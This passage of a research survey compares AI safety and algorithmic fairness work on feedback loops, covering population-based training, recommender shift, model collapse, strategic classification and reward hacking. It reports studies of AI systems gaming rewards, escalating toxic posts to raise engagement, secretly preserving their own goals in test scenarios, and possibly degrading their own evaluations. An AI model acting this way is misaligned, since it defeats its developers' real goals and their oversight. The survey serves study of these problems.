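Defecting raises the current reward by ½ but lowers the next one by 1, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −½. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the learning algorithm should optimize only the current reward and learn to defect. Cooperation is usually the good outcome in a prisoner's dilemma, but here it counts as failure because it means the agent has learned to improve its own future conditions.

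### Population-based training

Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed both tests.

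The likely reason is that a learner that happens to make its own task easier scores better at the next comparison and is copied. The selection process therefore rewards effects on the future, even though each learner still optimizes only for the present. Treutlein and Hudson later gave a similar warning that choosing between training methods for AI forecasters by total score can reward influence over outcomes.

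Population-based training sometimes failed the second test even when it compared learners after every step, so a longer time horizon does not fully explain the failures. Krueger and colleagues suggest that population-based training also picks up a correlation. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards. In a worked example with five cooperating agents, one agent switches to defection, earns ½, and has its strategy copied to a second agent. In the next round, the first agent earns −½ and ranks last.

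To check the explanation, they tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, without a population. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. This required special starting conditions, including an artificial memory of defecting after a defection. Without them, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment supports the proposed mechanism but does not show that it is common.

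### Context swapping and the recommender simulation

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. A learner that improves its future conditions then leaves the benefit to the next learner, so it gains no advantage in the ranking. This reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of ordinary training. One exception was a population of ten learners compared after every step, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

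The remedy did not work in a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. When the system shows someone an article, that type of user becomes more interested in similar articles. Users also become more or less loyal to the service, depending on how much they like what it shows them. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

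This simulation produces some shift by design, so the researchers tested whether population-based training would increase it. Across 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the service. A more accurate recommender might change its users more in any case, so the researchers also compared systems at the same accuracy. In that comparison, population-based training caused more shift only above 60% accuracy, and less at low accuracy.

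Context swapping had little effect on the shift here, probably because the copies of the environment diverged. A learner that moved between them had to serve user populations that needed different recommendations. Real services would have the same problem because they do not have identical copies of their users.

The main result also depends on the simulation's settings. It held when user types began in roughly equal numbers and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. Krueger and colleagues call the environment an extremely crude representation of reality, so the result is better evidence that the problem can occur than that it does on real platforms.

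### Harm to people and exploitation by learners

The urn model has no learner that optimizes for a high score. The department follows a fixed rule, and the feedback loop still causes harm. Removing every bad incentive from a policing system would therefore not be enough to make its patrols fair.

Yet the urn model also contains an incentive in Krueger and colleagues' sense. Suppose the city scores software on how often it correctly names the district of the next crime that a patrol finds. Always naming West is right 52% of the time when patrols are split evenly, and 91% of the time once West holds 90% of the records. If the city tried several products and kept the most accurate one, it would tend to select whichever had concentrated patrols the most. Ensign and colleagues' correction would not remove this incentive if the city still scored products on uncorrected finds.

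The recommender simulation has the opposite gap. Krueger and colleagues measured how much the mix of users and their interests changed, but not whether anyone was worse off. Users who stopped visiting may have lost a useful service, or may have been glad to leave. A fairness researcher would want to know which groups left and what they lost by leaving.

### The reference list and the dates

Krueger and colleagues write that they are "far from the first" to study the phenomenon they named. Their related-work section begins with medical prediction, including a case in which patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk from pneumonia because doctors already treated them more aggressively. A hospital that relied on this prediction might reduce these patients' care and so make the prediction false. The section also covers recommendation algorithms and safety research on incentives. Elsewhere,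 the paper cites Armstrong and O'Rourke's work on oracles for an example of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The list contains some work on fairness in the broad sense, including Safiya Noble's book on racism in search engines and *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), which applied one theory of incentives to both fairness and AI safety. It does not include the 2018 papers by Ensign and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues on feedback or delayed effects.

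The most relevant omission may be *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, a 2018 ICML paper by Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues that is not among the six landmarks. It studies minority users who leave a service because its model works badly for them, which gives their group even less weight when the model is retrained. Krueger and colleagues describe nearly the same process in their appendix, where an algorithm improves its score by driving away users whose behaviour is hard to predict. They cite a paper on recommendation algorithms by Virag Shah and colleagues for that effect.

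Krueger (2019) presented an early version of the work, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, at a safety workshop on 6 May 2019. That version could not have cited the founding paper on performative prediction, which Perdomo and colleagues first posted nine months later, on 16 February 2020. The full paper, which Krueger and colleagues posted on 19 September 2020, does not cite it either, although they had seven months to add a reference. The dates suggest that the two groups made the discovery independently and that Krueger and colleagues then missed the connection.

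The two ideas overlap closely. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes performative prediction as a distribution shift in response to the deployment of a predictive model, which could also define auto-induced distributional shift. However, Krueger and colleagues claim priority only for the problem of hidden incentives and its relation to training methods such as population-based training. This claim is reasonable because neither the urn model nor the 2020 performative prediction framework addresses that problem.

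David Krueger also co-wrote the safety agenda included in the earlier citation count, and that agenda cites none of the landmark papers on fairness dynamics either. The two omissions may reflect one researcher's reading more than the habits of the whole AI safety community.

### Data feedback loops

Models can also alter their own future data when their output ends up on the internet. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) studied what happens when developers collect that output and train on it. In each round of their setup, the training set gains m examples labelled by people and k examples labelled by the current model.

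In "Data Feedback Loops", Taori and Hashimoto proved that bias can stay within a limit when models are trained on data that earlier models labeled. Suppose each round adds m examples labeled by people and k labeled by a model. If training never produces a model whose bias differs from that of its data by more than δ on average, the total change in bias stays below δ(m + k)/m, however many rounds follow. The limit is 5δ when models label 80% of new examples and 2δ when they label half.

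The size of δ depends on how the model chooses labels. Suppose two thirds of a set of indistinguishable photos of female health workers have the label "nurse" and the rest have "doctor". A model that always picks the most likely label will label every photo it is given "nurse". If it labels 80% of the new photos, the share of "nurse" labels in the training data will drift from 67% towards 93%. A model that picks labels at random, in the proportions it has learned, keeps the share at two thirds.

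Sampling in proportion to the records does not stabilise the urn model of predictive policing, because where a patrol goes determines which crimes the department sees. Taori and Hashimoto, by contrast, assume that their model has no effect on which photos people take.

Their experiments gave mixed results:

- **Image classification:** In a set where half the pictures were dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by only 0.8 percentage points with 80% model-labelled additions. Accuracy also improved as the data grew, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would not have noticed the rising bias.
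- **Gender in photos of activities:** For activities where about 70% of the labels were female, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this reached 97% with 80% model-labelled additions and 95% with half. In activities with mostly male labels, predictions of "female" fell below 10%.
- **Text:** The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, and counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive writing. Over 13 rounds, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 per passage when the model searched for the likeliest text, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 when it sampled.

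The result for the likeliest text exceeded the theoretical limit, which the researchers had calculated from the first model's error. Training the model until it overfitted reduced the final count to 0.8 but made the model much worse at predicting new text.

Taori and Hashimoto's work on data feedback belongs to the fairness dynamics line. They present data feedback as a restricted case of performative prediction and strategic classification, and cite the founding papers of both, as well as *Fairness Without Demographics*. They do not cite Krueger and colleagues, even though both papers are about a deployed model that changes its own training data.

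### Model collapse

In 2023, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues drew wide attention to a related problem, now called model collapse, in which successive models train on text or images generated by earlier models and gradually lose the variety of the original human data. They published another paper on it in *Nature* in 2024.

Rare material disappears first when models are trained on text generated by earlier models. Suppose a model learns the exact frequency of every word in a collection of text, then generates a new collection of the same size. A word that appeared once in the original has about a 37% chance of being missing from the new collection, while a word that appeared ten times has about a 0.005% chance. A model trained only on the new collection cannot recover a missing word. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that the number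 of rounds before a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it appeared at the start. This could become a fairness problem if the rare words are used mainly by a small group of speakers.

These results assume that each generation replaces the last one's data. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reports that keeping some of the human data and adding generated data to it reduces the damage. The human examples in Taori and Hashimoto's setup and the residents' reports in the police urn model have the same stabilising effect. In all three cases, the system keeps receiving data that it did not shape.

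At least part of this literature connects to fairness dynamics through two citations. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) cites Taori and Hashimoto, who cite the founding paper on performative prediction.

### Feedback while a model is in use

A language model can enter a feedback loop without any retraining, through the text it receives as input. Alexander Pan and colleagues studied this in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). One of their examples is an agent that writes posts to increase engagement on Twitter. The agent reads its earlier posts and makes the next ones more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity.

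Pan and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. The model may repeatedly revise its output, as with the posts, or revise its overall plan after something goes wrong. They argue that tests on fixed sets of questions miss both, because the harmful behaviour appears only after the model's actions have changed its situation. Fairness researchers criticise static fairness tests for a similar reason. The paper connects the two lines of work through its subject as well as its authorship, since it treats feedback loops as a cause of reward hacking.

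### Training text about misbehaving AI

Safety researchers have recently begun to study another possible loop. People write about AI systems that deceive or seek power, developers train new models on that text, and the models might then learn to behave as the text describes. Alex Turner named this idea self-fulfilling misalignment in a 2025 essay.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran what they describe as the first controlled test. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, that differed mainly in the AI-related content of their training data. They trained one on ordinary web data and another on data with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the third, they added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving badly, and for the fourth, synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. In each case, the added documents made up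 about 1% of the training data.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, the model must design its successor and can either follow its developers' goals or secretly preserve its own. One set of questions covered the same scenarios as the synthetic documents. The other came from textbooks, and they wrote no documents to match it.

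| Training data | Misaligned choices, scenarios covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The evidence for harm from the added documents is weak. They raised misaligned choices by six points in the scenarios they covered and had no effect on the textbook questions. After further training to make the models helpful and safe, the model trained on these documents made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary data. Removing most AI discussion from the training data had a larger effect, which suggests that ordinary web text influences a model's predictions about how an AI system will behave. But the filtered model may simply have learned less about the situations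 in the questions.

The benefit of positive documents was much larger. It extended to the textbook questions and lasted through the later training. After that training, the model made misaligned choices in 9% of cases when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. However, Tice and colleagues did not repeat the training with different random starting points. Their models were also far smaller than current leading ones, and choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

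The experiment tests only half of a feedback loop, the effect of text on models. The loop would be complete only if the behaviour of those models changed what people write about AI and developers trained later models on the new text. Taori and Hashimoto's method of simulating repeated rounds could help test this.

Tice and colleagues cite safety research on deception, power-seeking and reward hacking, along with work on training language models. They do not cite performative prediction, data feedback loops or model collapse, although their hypothesis is about a self-fulfilling prediction.

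## People gaming classifiers and models gaming rewards

A loan applicant who learns what a bank measures can raise that measurement without becoming a better borrower, and a model in training can similarly raise the score its developers use without getting better at the intended task. The first problem is studied in research on strategic classification, and the second in AI safety research, where it is called reward hacking. Both fields start from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it, but their central papers hardly cite each other. Researchers on strategic classification can calculate the best rule when the designer knows how hard gaming is, while safety researchers mostly ask what can go wrong when the designer doesn't know this.

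### The strategic classification game

Students whose parents own many books tend to do better at school. If a college chose its students by the number of books at home, parents could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads. With this example, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, introduced a game between a Jury, which makes the decisions, and a Contestant, who stands for the people it judges. They published it at a conference the following year. The game has three steps:

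1. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. It knows how much people must pay to change their features.
2. The Contestant reads the rule and changes a person's features wherever acceptance is worth more than the change costs.
3. The Jury applies its rule to the changed features. It scores a point for each person who gets the decision that their original features deserved.

A person with features x therefore moves to Δ(x), the position y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y), where f(y) is 1 if the rule accepts y and 0 if it doesn't, and c(x, y) is the cost of moving from x to y. (The original paper uses 1 and −1, so acceptance raises f by 2.) The Jury chooses f so that f(Δ(x)) matches the correct decision as often as possible.

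Suppose a bank scores its applicants from 0 to 1, with equal numbers at every score, and those at 0.6 or more are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to each applicant, and raising a score costs 5 per unit. Nobody will pay more than 1, so nobody will raise their score by more than 0.2. The bank can set its bar at 0.6 and ignore the gaming, or raise it to 0.8 in anticipation:

| | Bar at 0.6 | Bar at 0.8 |
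|---|---|---|
| Who inflates their score | applicants from 0.4 to 0.6 | applicants from 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 20% of all applicants | none |
| Average spending per applicant | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The higher bar perfectly separates qualified from unqualified applicants, and total spending on inflating scores stays the same. But qualified applicants now do all of that spending. Half of them must inflate their scores to get a loan they already deserved, and doing so is harder for groups with higher costs.

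A single bar is the best rule only for certain costs. Hardt and colleagues call a cost separable if it equals the new position's value minus the old position's value, or zero if that difference is negative. People then move to the accepted position with the lowest value, so only that value matters. The Jury can find a nearly optimal bar from a sample of correctly labelled cases. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs look unrealistic, because moving between any two positions has zero cost in at least one direction. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method exists. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the game and considers a weaker target, a rule that is only locally optimal.

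Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimate of how hard gaming was for spammers was partly wrong.

### Gaming and real improvement

In the game, changing a person's features never changes their correct classification. Suppose the bank's applicants instead raise their scores by paying off old debts, which makes them better borrowers. With a bar at 0.6, everyone who starts at 0.4 or above qualifies, so the bank lends to 60% of its applicants, all of them good borrowers. With a bar at 0.8, it lends to only 40%, because applicants between 0.4 and 0.6 have no reason to raise their scores. The best bar therefore depends on whether raising a score makes someone a better borrower.

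*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement by cause and effect. Its example is a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. This rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better programmers, but it encourages gaming if good programmers simply contribute more, because applicants can then add contributions without gaining skill. Formally, a rule encourages improvement if the average true outcome is higher after people respond to it than before.

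They proved that anyone who can reliably design rules for improvement must also be able to work out what causes what. Suppose an analyst knows that open-source work and skill are directly linked, but not which causes the other. The analyst asks the designer for a rule that would raise skill in a setting where people can change only their open-source work. If such a rule exists, the work causes skill; otherwise, skill causes the work. By repeating this test, the analyst could learn the direction of every link among the variables. Observational data alone generally can't reveal these directions, so the designer must have some other source of causal knowledge, such as experiments. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise its effect on average.

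A good rule doesn't have to use only causal features. Miller and colleagues give the example of a coding test, which doesn't make anyone a better engineer. If learning some programming while preparing for the test takes less effort than drilling for the test alone, applicants will learn some programming, and their skill will rise.

Miller and colleagues cite one safety paper, a 2019 study by Tom Everitt and colleagues that uses causal diagrams to analyse an agent's incentives. They contrast it with their own work because it analyses the decision-maker's incentives, not those of the people being judged.

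### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Safety researchers had reached a similar causal distinction a year earlier. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, expanded a forum post by Garrabrant that listed four ways in which a measure can fail:

- **Regressional:** Selecting for a high measurement also selects for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If true quality and random error vary equally, and both follow a bell curve, someone who scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better.
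- **Extremal:** The measure tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. For example, the relation between height and wind speed changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere, so a rule learned near the ground fails higher up.
- **Causal:** Someone changes the measure in a way that does not affect the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades without teaching them anything.
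- **Adversarial:** Another agent with different goals exploits the measure. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, officials paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

When parents fill an attic with books to get their children into college, the failure is both adversarial and causal in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. The college creates the incentive, and the parents change the measure without changing whatever makes their children do well. Miller and colleagues' definition of gaming describes the same failure, but they don't cite Manheim and Garrabrant. None of Manheim and Garrabrant's seven references is about strategic classification either, although Hardt and colleagues had already quoted Goodhart's law in their introduction. Manheim and Garrabrant classify failures but don't calculate how a designer should respond to them, and the earlier work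 on strategic classification would have helped with that.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applied the four kinds to reward models, which learn to predict how highly people would rate an answer. Informative answers tend to be better and longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length. A language model trained on its scores will then write longer answers that are no better. Length plays the same part here as the parents' books. According to the paper, its experiments probably did not capture adversarial failures, because the models were too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, and the results might not hold for more capable models.

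In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimising a flawed measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large.

At least one paper links this part of the safety literature to AI ethics. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), by Thomas and Uminsky, summarises the four kinds and examines real cases of harm from metrics. A later paper that defines reward hacking cites it.

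### A formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, with a proxy, the reward that the designer actually gives the system. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′),

where J is a policy's expected total reward. In other words, the system could do better by the proxy and worse in reality.

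The paper's example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because leaving out the kitchen can hide a difference of only one room, which can turn a real advantage into a tie but can't reverse it.

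Even this second proxy fails if the robot can act at random. If it always cleans only the attic, it earns 1 from the proxy, and its work is worth 1. If it cleans the attic nine times out of ten and the kitchen every time, it earns only 0.9, but its work is worth 1.9. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that when the system can use any policy, including random ones, and the true reward is not the same for every policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value. If the system has only a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies always exist. They conclude that developers must prevent reward hacking by restricting the available policies, by controlling the optimisation, or by not relying on optimisation at all.

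The definition is very strict, as they acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the system would never find the troublesome policy in training. It also counts harmless cases, such as a dishwashing robot that could earn a low proxy reward by solving climate change instead. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition should say how low the true reward must fall before the behaviour counts as hacking.

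Skalse and colleagues begin with several examples of gaming, including universities that rejected their best applicants to look more selective, but their main text does not mention strategic classification. David Krueger co-wrote this paper too, so this omission is not independent of the earlier ones. The paper also cites Everitt's work on causal diagrams, as Miller and colleagues do.

### Objectives that leave something out

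Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied objectives that omit something people value. In their model, resources are limited, so a system can improve what its objective measures by taking resources from what the objective omits.

A simple case shows how bad this can get. Suppose a system divides 100 units of effort between speed and safety, the true value is ln(speed) + ln(safety), and the objective counts only ln(speed):

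| Speed | Safety | Objective | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 4.60 | 2.30 |

By the last row, the objective has almost stopped rising, while the true value can keep falling without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derived the conditions under which this happens for every incomplete objective. They also found that results can improve if the objective can refer to everything in the system's surroundings, or if people can revise it over time. The profit-maximising bank in the first lending example has the same kind of incomplete objective.

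### How far the analogy holds

In strategic classification, people game a model, while in reward hacking, a trained model games the reward its designers set. In both cases, designers should judge a measure by the behaviour it will produce. For example, the number of books in a child's home predicts success at school only until parents learn that it counts toward admission. Similarly, a reward model can rate ordinary answers correctly and still misjudge the answers that a language model learns to write when trained on its ratings.

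Keeping the rule secret is a poor defence in both settings. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often work out a hidden rule from its decisions. A model in training has an even better chance of doing so, because it receives a score for every attempt.

The causal result also carries over, and developers may be able to get causal knowledge more easily than banks can. A developer can pad thousands of answers with empty sentences and see whether readers find them any better, whereas a bank can't change its applicants' incomes at random. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes indirect substitutes for such an experiment, such as learning from how people respond when a lender changes its published rule. But the developer's experiment works only if readers can recognise a good answer, and on difficult tasks they may not be able to.

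Raising the bar does not carry over so easily. The bank could choose 0.8 only because it knew that nobody could gain more than 0.2. If it is wrong about the cost of gaming, the same bar makes mistakes:

| True cost per unit | Largest gain | Result of a bar at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | rejects qualified applicants from 0.6 to 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.2 | no mistakes |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | accepts unqualified applicants from 0.4 to 0.6 |
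| 0 | no limit | accepts everyone |

Developers don't have a complete list of the tricks a model might find, and a trick may take no effort to repeat once the model has learned it. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a designer who knows neither people's true features nor how much effort it takes them to game the classifier, and who learns from their responses over many rounds. Its method is guaranteed to lead to the best fixed rule if the same person returns each time or if new people keep coming from the same population. A model in training meets neither condition, because its abilities change from round to round.

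The designers' aims differ too. The bank wants to sort people and can tolerate inflated scores as long as the right people end up above the cutoff. A developer usually has one model and wants it to do better work. Correcting for inflation in the model's score would not improve its work, so Miller and colleagues' question about improvement is closer to the developer's problem than the original game is.

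The safety definition is also a poor fit for lending. Suppose an applicant can either inflate their credit score or do something that makes repayment more likely but doesn't affect the score. The score is then hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense, as is almost any real credit score. Yet the bar at 0.8 sorted applicants perfectly. The definition doesn't account for the effort or money gaming takes, so it can't be used to tell a flawed but useful measure from a worthless one. Its advantage is that it requires no assumptions about how the gamer searches for a better score.

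### Strategic and agnostic misalignment

*On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2020) also uses "strategic", but applies it to the learning system. It calls a misalignment strategic if the system changes the world while optimising its reward, and agnostic if the change comes later, as a side effect of using the finished system.

In their example of strategic misalignment, a company rewards self-driving cars for avoiding accidents, keeping to the legal speed and driving smoothly. The cars all stop, and when the passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive up and down the highway empty, which earns a high reward. Their example of agnostic misalignment is binge viewing, which emerged after Netflix improved its recommendations.

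They proved that learning from a fixed set of data is never strategic. The system chooses its predictions but not the examples, so it can't change the part of the world that matters under their definition. They conclude that most machine learning in use is safe from the alignment problem. They classify any later harm as a butterfly effect or malicious use, and not as specific to AI.

The proof assumes that predictions don't affect the data, an assumption that research on strategic classification and performative prediction drops. A credit model trained on last year's applicants is non-strategic by this definition, even if it shapes the data for the next model. The proof covers one round of training, not the cycle in which each model affects the next one's data. Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest that this cycle matters, since some training methods favoured learners that changed their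 own future data. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set aside as a butterfly effect the main subject of fairness dynamics research. They cite Nick Bostrom and several papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, but not Hardt and colleagues.

For systems that learn by trial and error in a simulator, they propose a human check. If a person watches 300 randomly chosen runs and finds nothing wrong, that person can be 95% confident that at most 1% of runs are misaligned. The check only works if the person can recognise a misaligned run, and they doubt that this is always possible. They imagine a chatbot that makes people happier by gradually making them less intelligent.

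### Reward hacking as an equilibrium

Two papers from 2026 use ideas that could connect the two lines of research, but neither cites work from the other line. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) uses a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that workers with several tasks neglect the ones that are hard to measure. Wang and Huang apply this result to an AI system that divides limited effort among several qualities of its output when its developers evaluate only some of them. They prove that, whatever the training method, the system's effort on the unmeasured qualities is never above the best level and generally below it.

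They also offer an index meant to predict the distortion before release. For a measured quality it is D = λ(r/w) + (1 − λ), and for an unmeasured one it is 1 − λ, where w is how much the developers value the quality, r is how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ is how much the evaluation, rather than the developers' real goals, drives the system. Suppose developers value accuracy, pleasantness and caution equally, with w = 1 and λ = 0.5. The evaluation rewards accuracy at 0.8 and pleasantness at 1.5 but does not reward caution, so the indices are 0.9, 1.25 and 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of effort, an equal split of effort would be best, but the system puts 31% into accuracy, 60% into pleasantness and just under 10% into caution.

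A measured quality can have an index above 1 without getting too much effort, contrary to what Wang and Huang state, because the qualities compete for the same effort. For example, if the evaluation rewarded accuracy at 1.5 and pleasantness at 5, accuracy would have an index of 1.25 but get only 14% of the effort. The index does correctly rank qualities that developers value equally and that respond to effort in the same way.

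In this model, the problem grows as developers give a system more tools, because each pair of tools may interact. If each tool and each pair adds one quality to check, 10 tools produce 55 qualities and 100 tools produce 5,050. Five checks per tool would cover 91% of the qualities with 10 tools and 10% with 100.

Wang and Huang's result depends on the evaluation leaving something out, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. They argue that one overall score would not solve the problem, because a single number gives the system only one dimension of feedback. But in Wang and Huang's model, the developers' true goal is also a single number, a weighted sum of all the qualities, and a score equal to that sum would cause no distortion. Wang and Huang also conjecture that a sufficiently capable system would start to degrade the evaluation itself.

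Although the title of Wang and Huang's paper refers to an equilibrium, only the AI system makes a choice in the main model. The evaluation is fixed, unlike the bank, which raises its threshold in anticipation of gaming. Research on strategic classification could supply that step, but Wang and Huang cite none of it. Their references cover economics and AI safety, including Skalse and colleagues. They do share a source in economics with the strategic classification literature, a 1991 paper by Holmström and Milgrom that Miller and colleagues also cite.

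### Causal features and another meaning of "alignment"

*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde et al., 2026) extends the causal version of the game. In its lending example, income affects whether people repay, while education only predicts repayment because both reflect a person's background. A rule that uses education encourages gaming, but one that uses only income can, under certain conditions, classify everyone correctly after they respond to it, because everyone who meets the threshold is actually able to repay.

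The conditions are demanding. There must be an income at which everyone repays, whatever their background, and applicants whose repayment is uncertain must be able to reach it. If both conditions hold, the bank doesn't need to know exactly how much people will spend to get a loan, and the rule still works if people later become willing to spend more. The counterpart in AI training would be a reward based only on features that cause good work, so that harder optimisation improves the work. Góis and colleagues don't pursue that idea, and tested their theory mainly on simulated data.

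Góis and colleagues use "alignment" to mean agreement between the interests of the institution and the applicants. Incentives are aligned if applicants are on average no worse off when the institution starts to anticipate their behaviour. When the bank raises its bar from 0.6 to 0.8, the 20% of applicants whom it used to accept wrongly each lose a loan worth 1, and total spending doesn't change. Applicants as a whole gain only if being wrongly accepted harms a person by more than 1, for example because they default and lose their home. Góis and colleagues' general formula gives the same answer. The average hides a shift in spending to qualified applicants between 0.6 and 0.8, who used to get the loan without spending anything.

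The paper cites no AI safety work, but its title contains both "robustness" and "alignment", so a keyword search like Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's would pick it up as a possible safety paper. Four of its six authors work at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Nikolaus Howe, the second author of the paper that defined reward hacking, was also at Mila when that paper appeared.

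## Long-term effects and who bears the cost

When a lender raises its approval threshold to stop applicants from gaming its score, qualified applicants must do more to get loans they already deserved, and this burden is heavier for some groups than others. Fairness researchers have measured the burden on each group, mostly in models with one lender and one score. Safety researchers also study harms that build slowly or fall outside a system's goal. Their work includes penalties for side effects and, more recently, accounts of how humanity might gradually lose control of its institutions. Researchers in the two fields ask similar questions but share almost no models.

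### The outcome curve

Liu and colleagues ask how one round of lending changes a group's average credit score. The bank lends to the group's least risky members first. The outcome curve plots the group's average change in score against the share of members who get a loan. The curve typically rises, flattens and then falls, because each further loan goes to a riskier borrower.

In their simulations, a repayment adds 75 points and a default removes 150. The ratio is the same as in the first lending example, so a loan again raises a borrower's score on average when the chance of repayment, p, is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment makes an average of p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4 per loan, so it lends only when p is above 0.8. Loans to people with p between two thirds and 0.8 would raise their scores on average but lose the bank money.

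Suppose the chances of repayment in a group are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the bank lends to a share β of the group, the average score changes by 75β − 112.5β² points:

| Share of group given loans | Lowest chance of repayment accepted | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | 0.80 | +10.5 |
| 33% | 0.67 | +12.5 |
| 47% | 0.53 | +10.5 |
| 67% | 0.33 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.20 | −12.0 |

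Liu and colleagues call a policy relatively harmful if the group gains less than it would from a bank that maximised profit. Here, that happens when the bank lends to less than 20% or more than 47% of the group. They call a policy actively harmful if the group's average score falls, which here happens when the bank lends to more than 67%.

A profit-maximising bank never causes active harm in the model, but only if the bank is more cautious than its borrowers need it to be. If the bank could sell its loans on, and lost only three dollars on a default for every seven it earned on a repayment, it would lend to everyone with a repayment probability above 0.3. The group's average score would then fall by 2.6 points, even without a fairness rule.

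### How a fairness rule moves the bank along the curve

Now add a second group, whose chances of repayment run evenly from 0.75 to 1. A bank that is free to choose lends to 80% of this group and 20% of the first. Demographic parity requires the same lending rate for both, and the bank picks the rate that earns it the most. If the first group makes up a share g of all applicants, that rate is 1/(1.25 + 3.75g):

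| First group's share of applicants | Lending rate under parity | Average change in its score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | +12.5 |
| 10% | 62% | +3.6 |
| 1 in 15 | 67% | 0 |
| 5% | 70% | −2.3 |

Without the rule, the first group would gain 10.5 points. The rule can therefore increase that gain, reduce it, eliminate it or turn it into a loss, depending only on the group's size. When the group is small, the bank would rather make bad loans to a few people than turn away many good customers. When the groups are equal in size, much of the harm falls on the second group, whose average gain drops from 42 points to 21.

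Equal opportunity can do the same kind of harm, but it can also be too strict and reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. This may happen when that group is very unequal internally, because a profit-maximising bank may already approve a larger share of its good borrowers than of the other group's. Both rules are more likely to help when the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's creditworthiness and so lends it too little.

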